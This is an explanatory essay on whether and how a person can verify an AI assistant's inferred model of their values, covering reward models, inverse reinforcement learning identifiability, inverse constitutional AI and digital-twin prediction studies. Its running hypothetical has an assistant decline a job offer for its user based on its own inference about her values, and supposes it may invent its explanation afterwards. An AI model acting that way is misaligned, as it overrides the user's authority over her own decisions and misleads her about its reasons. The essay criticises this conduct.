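# How people could check an AI's claim to have correctly inferred their values

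## What is an AI claiming when it says it knows your values?

AI systems that work for particular people often keep some representation of what those people care about. This representation, called a value model, may be a scoring function, a written profile or a pattern in the system's internal states. Developers want value models because instructions don't cover every situation. For example, nobody tells an assistant in advance what to do about every email. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, have long argued over which human attitudes a system should follow. Once a system has a value model of one person, a narrower question is how she, or anybody else, could find out whether it is right.

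A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which a person shows in a choice or a rating. A value is a lasting concern that explains many preferences and that the person would stand by on reflection. Someone who takes the train instead of the plane shows a preference. The reason might be concern for the climate, thrift, or a fear of flying that they would gladly lose. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) similarly describes values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. It describes preferences as dependent on how a person currently understands the options, and goals as often being strategies for pursuing a value.

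In a hypothetical case, Ana is a project manager at a logistics company, and for a year an AI assistant has had access to her messages and calendar, with permission to answer mail for her. During that year she told friends several times that she wanted a promotion. She also turned down two joint projects, put off discussing a senior post until somebody else got it, and did a piece of work alone that three colleagues had offered to share. Then another company offers her a more senior job, reporting to a director. The assistant declines the offer and tells Ana that although she says she wants promotion, she cares most about not depending on anyone.

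Two other explanations fit the same record. Ana may have been avoiding the manager who ran both joint projects and would have supervised the senior post and the shared work. Or she may have been too tired for the evening calls that came with the joint projects, the longer hours of the senior post, and the meetings that shared work requires. The best reply to the offer depends on which explanation is correct. If Ana prizes independence, she might well decline. If she wants to get away from her manager, she should probably accept, and if she is worn out, she might ask to start in the spring.

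Even the assistant's "but" is doubtful, because promotion and independence may not conflict. Ana could be planning to use a senior salary to stop depending on anyone, in which case promotion is her goal and independence is the value behind it.

### Four claims in one message

In its message, the assistant claims that its value model predicts Ana's choices, that the model correctly describes her reasons for them, that she would endorse the model on reflection, and that the assistant acts on it. Any of these four claims can be true while another is false.

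Suppose Ana was avoiding her manager. As long as she stays in her old job, where he runs most of the shared work, the independence account will keep predicting her refusals about as well as the true account would, even though it gives the wrong reason. The error will show only when she stops working with him, as she would have in the new job. Conversely, a correct account of her reasons can produce mediocre predictions, because even a person's strongest value does not settle every choice. Ana may really prize independence and still say yes to the next joint project because a friend asked her or the bonus is large.

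Now suppose that a dislike of depending on people did drive all of Ana's refusals, and that it goes back to a business partner who once left her with his debts. On reflection, Ana might call this dislike a scar and wish it gone. The assistant would then have found the true cause of her behaviour but mistaken it for a value. Suppose instead that she refused because she was tired all year, but she reads the assistant's sentence, thinks about it for a month and sincerely decides that she wants her life to be about independence. She now endorses the assistant's account, but it is still a false explanation of the past year.

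The claim about what the assistant acts on is more about the assistant than about Ana. Its profile of her may list independence first, but something else may have caused the refusal, perhaps a learned tendency to favour replies that keep her calendar clear. The assistant may then have composed its explanation afterwards. In that case, even a perfect profile wouldn't help her predict how the assistant will treat the next offer. An assistant can also act faithfully on a profile that is entirely wrong. That is bad for Ana in the short run, but it at least gives her something to correct.

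A streak of good forecasts, then, is evidence about prediction, and it leaves the other three claims more or less where they were.

### Correct by what standard?

"Right" is also ambiguous. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, her revealed preferences, her informed preferences, her interests and her values. A model of one person can be checked against four standards that cover most of this list: what she chooses, what she says, what she would endorse, and what is good for her.

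An economist of the revealed-preference school would judge Ana's values by her choices rather than her words, because choosing means giving something up. The AI researcher Stuart Russell also takes human preferences as the target, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that a system might learn them from behaviour. By this standard the assistant has a fair case, since Ana kept refusing. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. All four problems could apply to Ana. Her refusals don't show which feature of the project she was refusing. She may have believed that the senior post paid less than it did. Her preference may be harming her, if working alone is what wears her out. And if the company had passed her over before, she may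 have adapted her wishes to what she thought she could get.

Anyone who holds that a competent adult has authority over her own life will put more weight on what Ana says, as a lawyer does when taking a client's instructions. Ana said she wanted a promotion. The serious version of this standard goes by what she means rather than her literal words, and Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against extreme literalism. He also points out that a clearly expressed intention can still be faulty. Ana may have talked about promotion because her friends were all getting one.

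Philosophers who defend ideal-adviser theories hold that a person's good is what a better-informed version of herself would recommend. They would ask what Ana would endorse under better conditions, which corrects for the misunderstanding about the salary. But data on this are scarce, because nobody has observed Ana after she has slept properly for two weeks and read the contract.

The last standard is what is good for Ana. A doctor or a worried parent might use it, and so would a philosopher who thinks that health and friendship benefit people whether or not they want them. Applying this standard requires a theory of the good life, and Ana's agreement is not enough to show that the assistant is right. An assistant that correctly identifies what is good for her could still be quite wrong about what she values.

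Defining a value as a concern that explains many preferences and survives reflection combines two of these standards. An account of Ana's values must fit both her choices and what she would stand by on reflection. This makes a value harder to establish than a pattern of choice or a considered opinion, but dropping either requirement would be worse. Any flattering ideal would count as one of her values if the definition left out her choices, and any compulsion would count if it left out reflection.

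### No answer key

Nobody, including Ana, has written down her values, and she never needed to state them to live by them. She therefore has no answer key for checking the assistant's description of them. She has scattered memories and reactions, and sometimes a feeling that a description is off, though she can't say where. The assistant has every message with its date and can cite a dozen of them in one paragraph, so Ana could easily be right about her values and still lose an argument about them.

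A language model's fluency makes its account of someone's values harder to judge. When a human biographer gives a detailed and coherent account of somebody, it usually took long acquaintance and much thought, so readers have some reason to treat the coherence as a sign of insight. A language model can quickly produce the same coherence for almost any hypothesis. If Ana told her assistant to argue that she had been avoiding her manager, it could write an equally polished paragraph and cite many of the same messages, so she can't use the quality of the writing to tell which account is right. Judging by the writing may even bias her toward accounts that are too simple, because the truth about a year of someone's life is quite likely a mixture (somewhat tired, somewhat wary of one man, fond of working alone on Fridays), and a mixture makes a duller paragraph than a single hidden theme.

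### How developers build value models

One common route starts from ratings. People compare two options, usually two responses from an AI system, and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model on these comparisons: a network that gives each option a single score, which should track how much people prefer it. The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley-Terry model, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, treats every item as having a hidden strength and every observed preference as a noisy reflection of those strengths. In the form that reward models use, it reads:

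P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options. Suppose a reward model gives a freelance contract a score of 2.0 and a closely supervised post 0.5. The gap is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability is 1/1.22, or about 0.82. The model predicts that Ana would pick the contract in roughly 82 of 100 such comparisons. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give about 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give about 0.82.

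Training reverses this reasoning and infers unknown scores from known choices. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the option the person picked. With a gap of 1.5 in favour of the contract, the penalty is 0.20 if Ana picked the contract and 1.70 if she picked the post. The procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty over all the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

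*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four strong assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single score determines them, only the difference in scores matters, and comparisons are independent, with no effect of who is doing the rating. These assumptions often fail in practice. Ana could break transitivity for ordinary reasons, preferring one job to a second for the pay, the second to a third for the hours, and the third to the first for the people. No set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Developers also tend to pool ratings from many people, so the resulting score may not describe any one person's preferences. A reward model that ranks the contract above the post predicts a preference without giving a reason for it, so a reader who explains the ranking with "because she values independence" is adding that reason.

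A second method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers values from behaviour. A program takes a record of what someone did and searches for a scoring function under which those actions would have been sensible. It has to assume something about how well people pursue what they want, because Ana's calendar would show the same skipped meeting whether she thought it was worthless or was too tired to face it.

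The third route is conversation. A language model reads someone's messages and writes a profile of what matters to that person, often with quotations as evidence. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) describes such profiles, written from a month of chats. A profile is the easiest kind of value model to read, and so to dispute, but it is also the kind in which fluent writing can do the most harm. The routes mix in practice. An assistant like Ana's would hold a written profile of her, but its developer may well have shaped its general habits with a reward model trained on other people's ratings. Either the profile or the reward model could have tipped the decision about the job.

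### Assistants that act on what they infer

By late 2026, an AI that misjudges a person's values can do more than annoy them. On 29 October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to "understand human intentions and values" to use good judgment where their instructions are silent. The new text is founded on faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that this means understanding what people actually want instead of following their words to the letter.

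OpenAI also set limits that apply to Ana's case. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so undermines human agency. GPT may raise considerations that a user might accept on reflection, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model must also keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, must not turn a one-off request into a standing preference, and must never let inferred preferences override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. Under these rules, Ana's assistant was wrong to decline the job, whether or not it had understood her. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

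OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes them as able to browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they "learn what matters to you" and look for ways to help before the user asks. In one of the company's examples, a dot notices that a television has dropped in price but starts a refund request only once the owner approves. As further safeguards, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts.

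An approval step would have saved Ana's job offer, but it would not have shown her whether the assistant was right about her values. Much of what a value model does also never reaches an approval step. Another of OpenAI's examples is a dot that watches for apartments matching the user's budget and preferences. The user can turn down any apartment the dot shows her, but if it has her preferences wrong, she will not see the ones it wrongly left out.

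## Can a person's choices single out one account of their values?

Choices are the evidence about a person that an assistant can collect most easily. Ana's assistant had a year of them, but even ten years would not guarantee that it reached the right account of her values, because for some questions more evidence of the same kind never helps. Statisticians call a value model identifiable if the available evidence, in unlimited quantity, could single it out. Value models inferred from choices alone are usually not identifiable, and researchers have worked out fairly exactly why.

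### Four accounts that fit the same refusals

Ana turned down or avoided four options, each of which would have made her depend on colleagues, put her under her manager's authority and added to her workload. We can see what her refusals can establish by scoring each option relative to carrying on as before. The score starts at +1 for whatever made the option attractive and loses points for each of the three drawbacks. The Bradley-Terry formula treats this score as the gap in value between accepting and carrying on as before, and converts it into the probability that she accepts.

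The accounts of Ana differ in how they divide four penalty points among the drawbacks. The independence account puts all four on dependence on people, the manager account puts them all on her manager, and the tiredness account puts them all on the workload. A mixed account puts two on dependence and one on each of the others. Since every past offer had all three drawbacks, every account gives each of those offers a score of 1 − 4 = −3, which means about a 5% chance that Ana would accept. In the new job she would report to a director, so her manager would no longer be a drawback. If she could start in the spring, after a rest, the workload would stop mattering too.

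| Account of Ana | Past offers | New job, starting now | New job, starting in spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Avoiding her manager | 5% | 73% | 73% |
| Tiredness | 5% | 5% | 73% |
| Mixture | 5% | 12% | 27% |

A thousand more offers like the old ones would not separate these accounts, because the refusals fix only the sum of the three penalties.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that two real options may differ along thousands of dimensions at once, and that the standard model treats every difference as an equally plausible cause of the choice. In the paper's example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that she liked the small classes rather than Brown's earlier place in the alphabet, but nothing in the model rules out the alphabetical explanation.

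In Ana's case, the obvious remedy is to watch her decide about projects that other managers run. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity experimental, because it comes from observing someone in too few situations and new experiments can remove it. They distinguish it from representational ambiguity, which no experiment can remove. For example, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 rank four options exactly as scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 do, so choices that follow the ranking can't show which set is the real one. This is harmless, because an assistant would give the same advice with either set. If all ambiguity were of these two kinds, an experimenter could eventually learn everything worth knowing about Ana's values.

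### Values and the way a person pursues them

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from recorded behaviour, faced a harder problem from the start. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) named degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that a large set of scoring functions, or reward functions, makes the same behaviour optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. If nothing matters to Ana, refusing a joint project is as good as accepting it or doing anything else that year, so her whole record is optimal. Ng and Russell proposed a heuristic, which was to choose a reward function under which the observed behaviour differs as much as possible from worse behaviour. This rules out the zero reward, but nothing in Ana's record shows that the heuristic picks the true reward function.

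Ng and Russell also assumed that the person acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the person is. They describe a person as a reward function, which stands for what she wants, paired with a planner, which stands for how she turns wants into actions, including her biases and lapses. The observer sees only the resulting actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. They proved this in one line, by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.

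A small change to Ana's formula shows how bad this can get. Multiply the score by a number β, which stands for how reliably she acts on what she wants:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × score))

The chance that Ana accepts is 5% with β = 1 and a score of −3, as before, and it is also 5% with β = −1 and a score of +3. The second Ana really wants joint projects but systematically does the opposite of what she would like. If the signs are reversed for every option, the two Anas act alike in every possible situation, so the experiments that would separate her manager's effect on her choices from the effect of her tiredness can't distinguish them. Yet a helpful assistant should keep joint projects away from the first Ana and sign the second one up for as many as possible.

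Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a general preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second Ana, even though nobody would believe in her. They measured the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, the most general version of Occam's razor they know of. Turning a rational agent with reward R into an anti-rational agent with reward −R takes two minus signs, so the two accounts are about equally simple.

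The razor may even favour absurd accounts over sensible ones. Any account that fits must contain enough information to generate Ana's behaviour. The account on which she cares about nothing and just acts as she does contains little else, so it is close to the shortest possible. A sensible account must also specify which of her actions were mistakes and how large each one was. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate how much detail this requires with anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to shift what people will pay. A full account would have to explain, for instance, why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

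This second argument is weaker than the one about minus signs. Program length depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. They also only conjecture that sensible accounts are complex, and their support for this is mostly qualitative. But the argument about minus signs is enough to show that simplicity alone will not identify the right pair.

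In 2015 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion without the formalism. He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, but he judged it wide open.

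Christiano's reason is that developers can no longer use predictive accuracy as a guide. They normally improve a model by making it predict better, but a perfect predictor of Ana would only reproduce her decisions, including those she makes when she is exhausted. To do better than imitate her, an assistant has to know which of her choices to discard as errors, and the table does not mark them. Christiano called the error model, which identifies those choices, "the main affair".

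In the formula with β, we can infer only the product of β and the gap between the two scores from a person's choices. Suppose Ana chooses solitary over shared work in 82 of 100 cases in the morning and in 68 of 100 late in the evening. The product is then about 1.5 in the morning and 0.75 in the evening. The gap may have halved because she cares half as much about working alone once the day is over, or β may have halved because she decides less reliably when she is tired. Her choices fit both explanations equally well. But under the first, the assistant should treat her evening choices as a real change of taste, and under the second, it should trust her morning choices.

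Christiano acknowledged that the approach works in narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of error is about right. His example was driving from one place to another, which he contrasted with designing a city or running a company. Much of what a personal assistant does, such as finding a free hour for a meeting, is probably closer to driving, but answering a job offer is not.

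### What unlimited data would settle

Data from a person can narrow down their values further under stronger assumptions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much further, assuming that the learning program has the right model of how the person produces the data and that the data are unlimited. For each common source of data, they sorted reward functions into groups whose members would generate exactly the same data, so no amount of data from that source can tell the members of a group apart.

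Behaviour that is always optimal turns out to be among the least informative sources. It shows which action is best in each situation and nothing about how much better it is, so the scores can change in any way that keeps the best actions best. A person who is noisily rational, and so makes more mistakes when the options are close, reveals more. If Ana picks one option 95% of the time and another only 55% of the time, the frequencies measure how strongly she prefers each to its alternative. Some ambiguity remains even then. One example is potential shaping, which pays a bonus for arriving in a situation and takes it back on leaving. Written out, it replaces the reward R for moving from situation s to situation s′ with

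R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the bonus attached to each situation and γ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. The bonuses cancel along the way, so the same behaviour would fit an Ana who is delighted on the day she gets a post and an Ana whose satisfaction comes in small amounts over the years she holds it.

Comparisons identify a person's values best. If a noisily rational person compares all possible stretches of behaviour, including very short ones, unlimited data determine the reward for everything that can happen. A person who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the options. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends very heavily on the precise form of the noise. The learner must know how often people err at each level of difficulty before it can infer how strongly they prefer one option to another from their errors.

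*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) also shows that, under a standard model of noisy behaviour, an observer can recover a person's reward up to a constant by watching them act on it in sufficiently different environments, or under two different rates of discounting the future. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that more environments do not help, because Cao and colleagues fix the planner in advance, while Armstrong and Mindermann leave it open.

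### The same problem in words

A plain-language description of a person's values might leave less room for rival accounts than a reward function, which is a long list of numbers. The best-studied attempt at such a description starts from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model gives feedback according to a constitution, a short list of principles written by developers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process. The method starts with a set of choices between pairs of texts and searches for the constitution of at most n principles with which a language model can best reproduce those choices.

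Their algorithm has five steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model looks at one pair at a time, together with the person's choice, and suggests principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. **Cluster.** Because the model works on each pair separately, it proposes many near-duplicates. The program converts the principles into vectors that represent their meaning and groups similar ones.
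3. **Deduplicate.** It draws one principle at random from each group and drops the rest.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and votes for the first text, for the second, or for neither if the principle is irrelevant. The program counts how often the votes match the person's choices.
5. **Filter.** It discards principles that do not help, along with those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones. The top n become the constitution.

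Findeis and colleagues first tried this on thirty artificial pairs that they generated from three rules: prefer cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The resulting constitutions often came close to these rules, so the method can find a few simple principles when those principles produced the choices.

Tests on real ratings are harder to interpret. On AlpacaEval, a collection of human judgements about AI responses, a model with a constitution agreed with people about as often as the same model without one, whose default choices already matched most of the raters'. Findeis and colleagues then reversed every label, marking the response people had rejected as "preferred". The model agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one. This is better evidence that a constitution can carry information, because the model's default choices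 no longer matched most of the labels. On ordinary ratings, good agreement may show little about whether the principles are right. Findeis and colleagues describe a constitution as a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), Clifford, Amir and colleagues, including Findeis, measured how non-unique the constitution is. They ran the algorithm on three collections of ratings with six language models and scored the constitutions on choices withheld from the algorithm. On average, a language model following a constitution reproduced 64.5% of these choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A refined version of the algorithm, which drops weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones using cases where they failed, reached 65.5%.

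Two of the constitutions describe quite different people. Both came from PRISM, a set of conversations in which raters from many countries chose between AI responses. DeepSeek v3.1 produced principles about showing understanding for the user's concern, attending to relationships and fully embodying a character. GPT-4o mini produced a list that favoured responses that invite the user to say more, avoid repetition and give practical advice on cash flow. The first list reproduced 65.7% of the held-out choices and the second 66.0%. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores matched closely, so it shows that such ties occur but not how common they are. The tie may also be partly due to the models that applied the lists. If both models would have agreed with many of the raters anyway, the constitutions contributed less to the scores than it appears, and neither score is much evidence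 of the raters' reasons.

### Why a list of principles is not a decision rule

Suppose the assistant gives Ana a constitution of three principles: choose work that she can do alone, choose the higher salary, and choose the shorter commute. She must choose between a freelance contract, which she could do alone, and a senior post with a better salary and a shorter commute. If each principle has one vote, the post wins by two to one. If the first principle takes priority, the contract wins. A language model might give the commute little weight and then balance working alone against money in some way of its own. Each of these procedures follows the list faithfully, because the list has no instructions for resolving conflicts between principles, deciding when a principle applies, or choosing when none of them fits.

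Clifford and colleagues measured how much this gap matters by keeping the principles fixed and changing the procedure. A language model acting as judge and a simple majority vote of the principles chose the same response in 73.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random. Refining the principles raised agreement to 78.4%, so better wording helps, but in more than a fifth of cases the outcome still depended on the procedure, which the constitution does not specify.

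The study also tried to learn the missing rule from the data by training decision trees on the principles' votes. With the original principles, a single tree reproduced 58.0% of the held-out choices and a large ensemble of trees 61.3%, both below the language model's 64.5%. This is partly because a tree needs many endpoints to reproduce a majority vote exactly. Clifford and colleagues proved that it needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints for d principles, or 32,768 for 31 principles, and they had at most 800 training examples per collection. With the refined principles, a plain majority vote came within a percentage point of the language model (64.6% against 65.5%). Developers who want a rule that people can inspect may therefore not have to give up much accuracy.

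Different models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed about which response it favoured in 72.2% of cases for the original principles and 73.0% for the refined ones. One model that judged the same original principles repeatedly agreed with itself in 80.5% of cases. A good part of the disagreement is therefore inconsistency, and the remaining seven or eight points reflect different readings of the same words. Stronger models may well close some of that gap. The weakest of the six, GPT-5.4-nano, pulled the average down, while DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed in almost 80% of cases, and all six were well behind the best models of late 2026. But even stronger models could not recover a ranking of the principles from a list that does not include one.

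Ana's profile might say "values independence". If the developer then replaces the underlying model, the assistant could start to treat her mail differently even though the profile hasn't changed. To know what the assistant takes her to value, she has to check the profile together with the model that applies it.

### What the choices could have revealed

A person's choices can reveal a preference about a feature only if the options differed in that feature. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences, which concern features that differ between the options, from expressed preferences, which concern features that predict the choice. If both options in every pair are equally traditional, the ratings cannot show whether people prefer tradition. Likewise, nobody offered Ana a senior post with a different manager, so her record doesn't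 show whether she would have wanted one.

Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired responses to find measurable features without guessing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-describes a long vector of numbers in terms of a few active features. Theirs had 32 features, with about four active for each pair. A language model then gave each feature a short description, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimated how much the feature raised or lowered a response's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

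They applied this to seven datasets. In two of them, PRISM and Community Alignment, the raters had the same instruction to start conversations about values. The PRISM responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question, while the Community Alignment responses differed in content, such as whether they stressed sustainability. These differences arose because the developers generated the responses in different ways, but an analyst comparing the two groups of raters could easily mistake them for differences in what the raters care about.

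The features account for a fair amount of the raters' choices. On average they achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. Some raters in Community Alignment had also written down why they chose as they did, and at least one active feature matched the written reason in 60.4% of cases. Four inactive features picked at random matched in 33.3%, so many matches could occur by chance, but the difference is large. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure the features cause anyone's preference. Raters might favour responses with headings because they like headings, or because such responses also tend to be better organised.

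### Assumptions from outside the data

However, people infer each other's values every day and often agree about them. Ana's friends would dismiss the idea that she secretly loves joint projects and always does the reverse of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their impossibility result applies to human observers too. They therefore conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which aims are likely.

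One such assumption is that people usually act to get what they want. This makes β positive, which on its own rules out the anti-rational Ana, and hardly anyone would object to it. Other assumptions are open to dispute. Ana's record does not settle whether her late-evening choices are errors or a part of her life that deserves respect, so somebody has to decide. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between people in one culture, and within one person from one occasion to the next. An assistant that sorts Ana's choices into real preferences and mistakes is therefore applying somebody's view of good judgement, probably the developer's unless she has had a say in it.

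Researchers disagree about how much a slightly wrong assumption matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the usual models of human behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too could construct small biases that ruin the inference, but they also identified conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. They checked this theory on simulated and human data. If those conditions hold, advances in psychology make value models better, which is a good argument for doing the psychology. This is less reassuring for Ana, who would need to know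 that her own departures from rationality are harmless ones.

Language models offer a newer source of assumptions, because they have absorbed much of what people say about why they choose things. Wojtowicz and colleagues asked one to list plausible reasons for choosing each option, reduced these to ten dimensions, and allowed their preference model to use only those. About 450 people made twenty choices each between actions in moral dilemmas, and about as many chose between films. Compared with ten random dimensions, the plausible ones raised accuracy on held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films. The gain shows that common sense about people's reasons helps predict what individuals choose. But it reflects the reasons people usually have, so it should work worst for those whose reasons are unusual. If Ana avoids shared work because a partner once left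 her with his debts, a list of typical reasons may not include hers.

The person could supply the missing assumption herself by correcting the reasons the model attributes to her. In the same study, such corrections helped with the dilemmas. With the films, people who could strike out wrong inferences preferred the resulting summaries, but those summaries predicted their choices no better than before.

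### When the difference does not matter

The ambiguity might not matter if the rival accounts lead to the same action. According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. They found that most sources of data meet this condition when the purpose is to choose the best action in the environment where the data came from. If Ana's assistant only ever had to deal with more joint projects under the same manager, it could decline them for her without knowing why she dislikes them.

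Skalse and colleagues proved that a fairly small change in the environment is enough to end the guarantee. Suppose that joint projects at Ana's company turn out well half the time and badly half the time, and that her choices show an average value of +1 for taking part. Good and bad outcomes could then be worth +1 each to her, or +4 and −2, or −10 and +12, since all three pairs average +1. Now she moves to a company where projects always turn out well. Taking part is worth +1, +4 or −10, depending on which pair was the true one, and her old choices are equally consistent with each. More generally, if the consequences of an action have changed, then for any value one picks, some reward function fits all the old data perfectly and gives the action that value. The theorem relies on rewards that depend on how things turn out, which people generally do care about, and Skalse and colleagues note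 that it does not carry over to simpler kinds of reward function.

The job offer is a change of this sort for Ana, and her four refusals give no evidence about whether the independence account's 5% or the manager account's 73% is closer to the truth. Personal agents make such cases common because much of their work is finding options the user has not come across before.

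## How much does it prove if the AI predicts your next choices?

Before Ana trusts her assistant with another job offer, she could have it predict decisions of hers that it has not seen and count how often it is right. This test, called held-out prediction, is a common way to check models of individual people. A good score would be some evidence for the assistant's account of her values, because there is no particular reason to expect a made-up account to predict well. It would not establish why she chooses as she does, and how strong the evidence is depends on what else could have produced the score.

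### What a fair test needs

Suppose the assistant profiles Ana using the first nine months of her messages, then predicts how she answered each invitation in the last three. The tester hides her actual answers until all the predictions are in. The messages are split by date because, if the tester hid a random tenth of them instead, the assistant might find a later email in which Ana apologised for declining. Even with a split by date, the earlier messages may contain some of the answers. For example, Ana may have written in March that she would skip a conference in November. The tester has to remove such cases or count them separately, because the assistant can find an answer in the record without understanding why Ana gave it.

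The score also needs a baseline. If Ana turned down 80 of the 100 invitations, a rule that always predicts a refusal scores 80%, so an assistant that scores 82% has learned very little about which invitations she accepts. A stricter tester would also give the same language model only Ana's age, job and city instead of the profile. Language models can predict a good deal about project managers in general, and those predictions aren't evidence of insight into Ana.

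A perfect score isn't a sensible target either, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. If Ana answered the same questions again two weeks later, she would change some of her answers, perhaps because her mood was different or because she never had a firm view. Researchers therefore usually compare the AI's score with her test-retest agreement, the share of her answers that stay the same.

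### What two hours of interview add

Most of the evidence comes from studies of digital twins, which are language models that receive detailed information about one real person and answer questions as that person would. A digital twin need not contain any statement of the person's values, so these studies test little besides prediction.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues built AI twins of 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

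The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 each person's material but withheld the answers it had to predict. Because the interview might have covered the survey's questions in other words, they also screened all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates, checked the flagged pairs by hand and dropped 27 survey questions, which left 150.

The table shows how often each method picked the same answer as the participant. The next-to-last column gives this score as a percentage of how often participants agreed with themselves. The last column shows how much of the gap between the most common answer's score and that self-agreement rate each method closed.

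| Method | Accuracy | Ratio to retest | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% | below zero |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

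The best digital twin without extra training gained 13.5 points over giving everyone the most common answer, out of a possible 20.2, or 67%. This is more informative than the 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5) that a company selling digital twins would probably quote, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% on that scale without distinguishing between any two people.

That is a considerable achievement, because the 13.5 points must come from telling people apart. A program that gives everyone the same answer to a question can't beat the most common answer in the sample. Park and colleagues also compared the twins with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. The demographic twins' answers matched the generic simulation's 75% of the time and their own human's only 61% of the time. With the interview and the survey, the match with the human rose to 73%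 and the match with the generic simulation fell to 64%.

It is less clear that the twins succeeded because they got anyone's values right. Even after the screening, the interviews contained the answer to about one scored question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. In one of the paper's examples, a participant mentions being enrolled in school, and the model infers that they probably have no supervisor at work, which is sensible but has nothing to do with what they care about.

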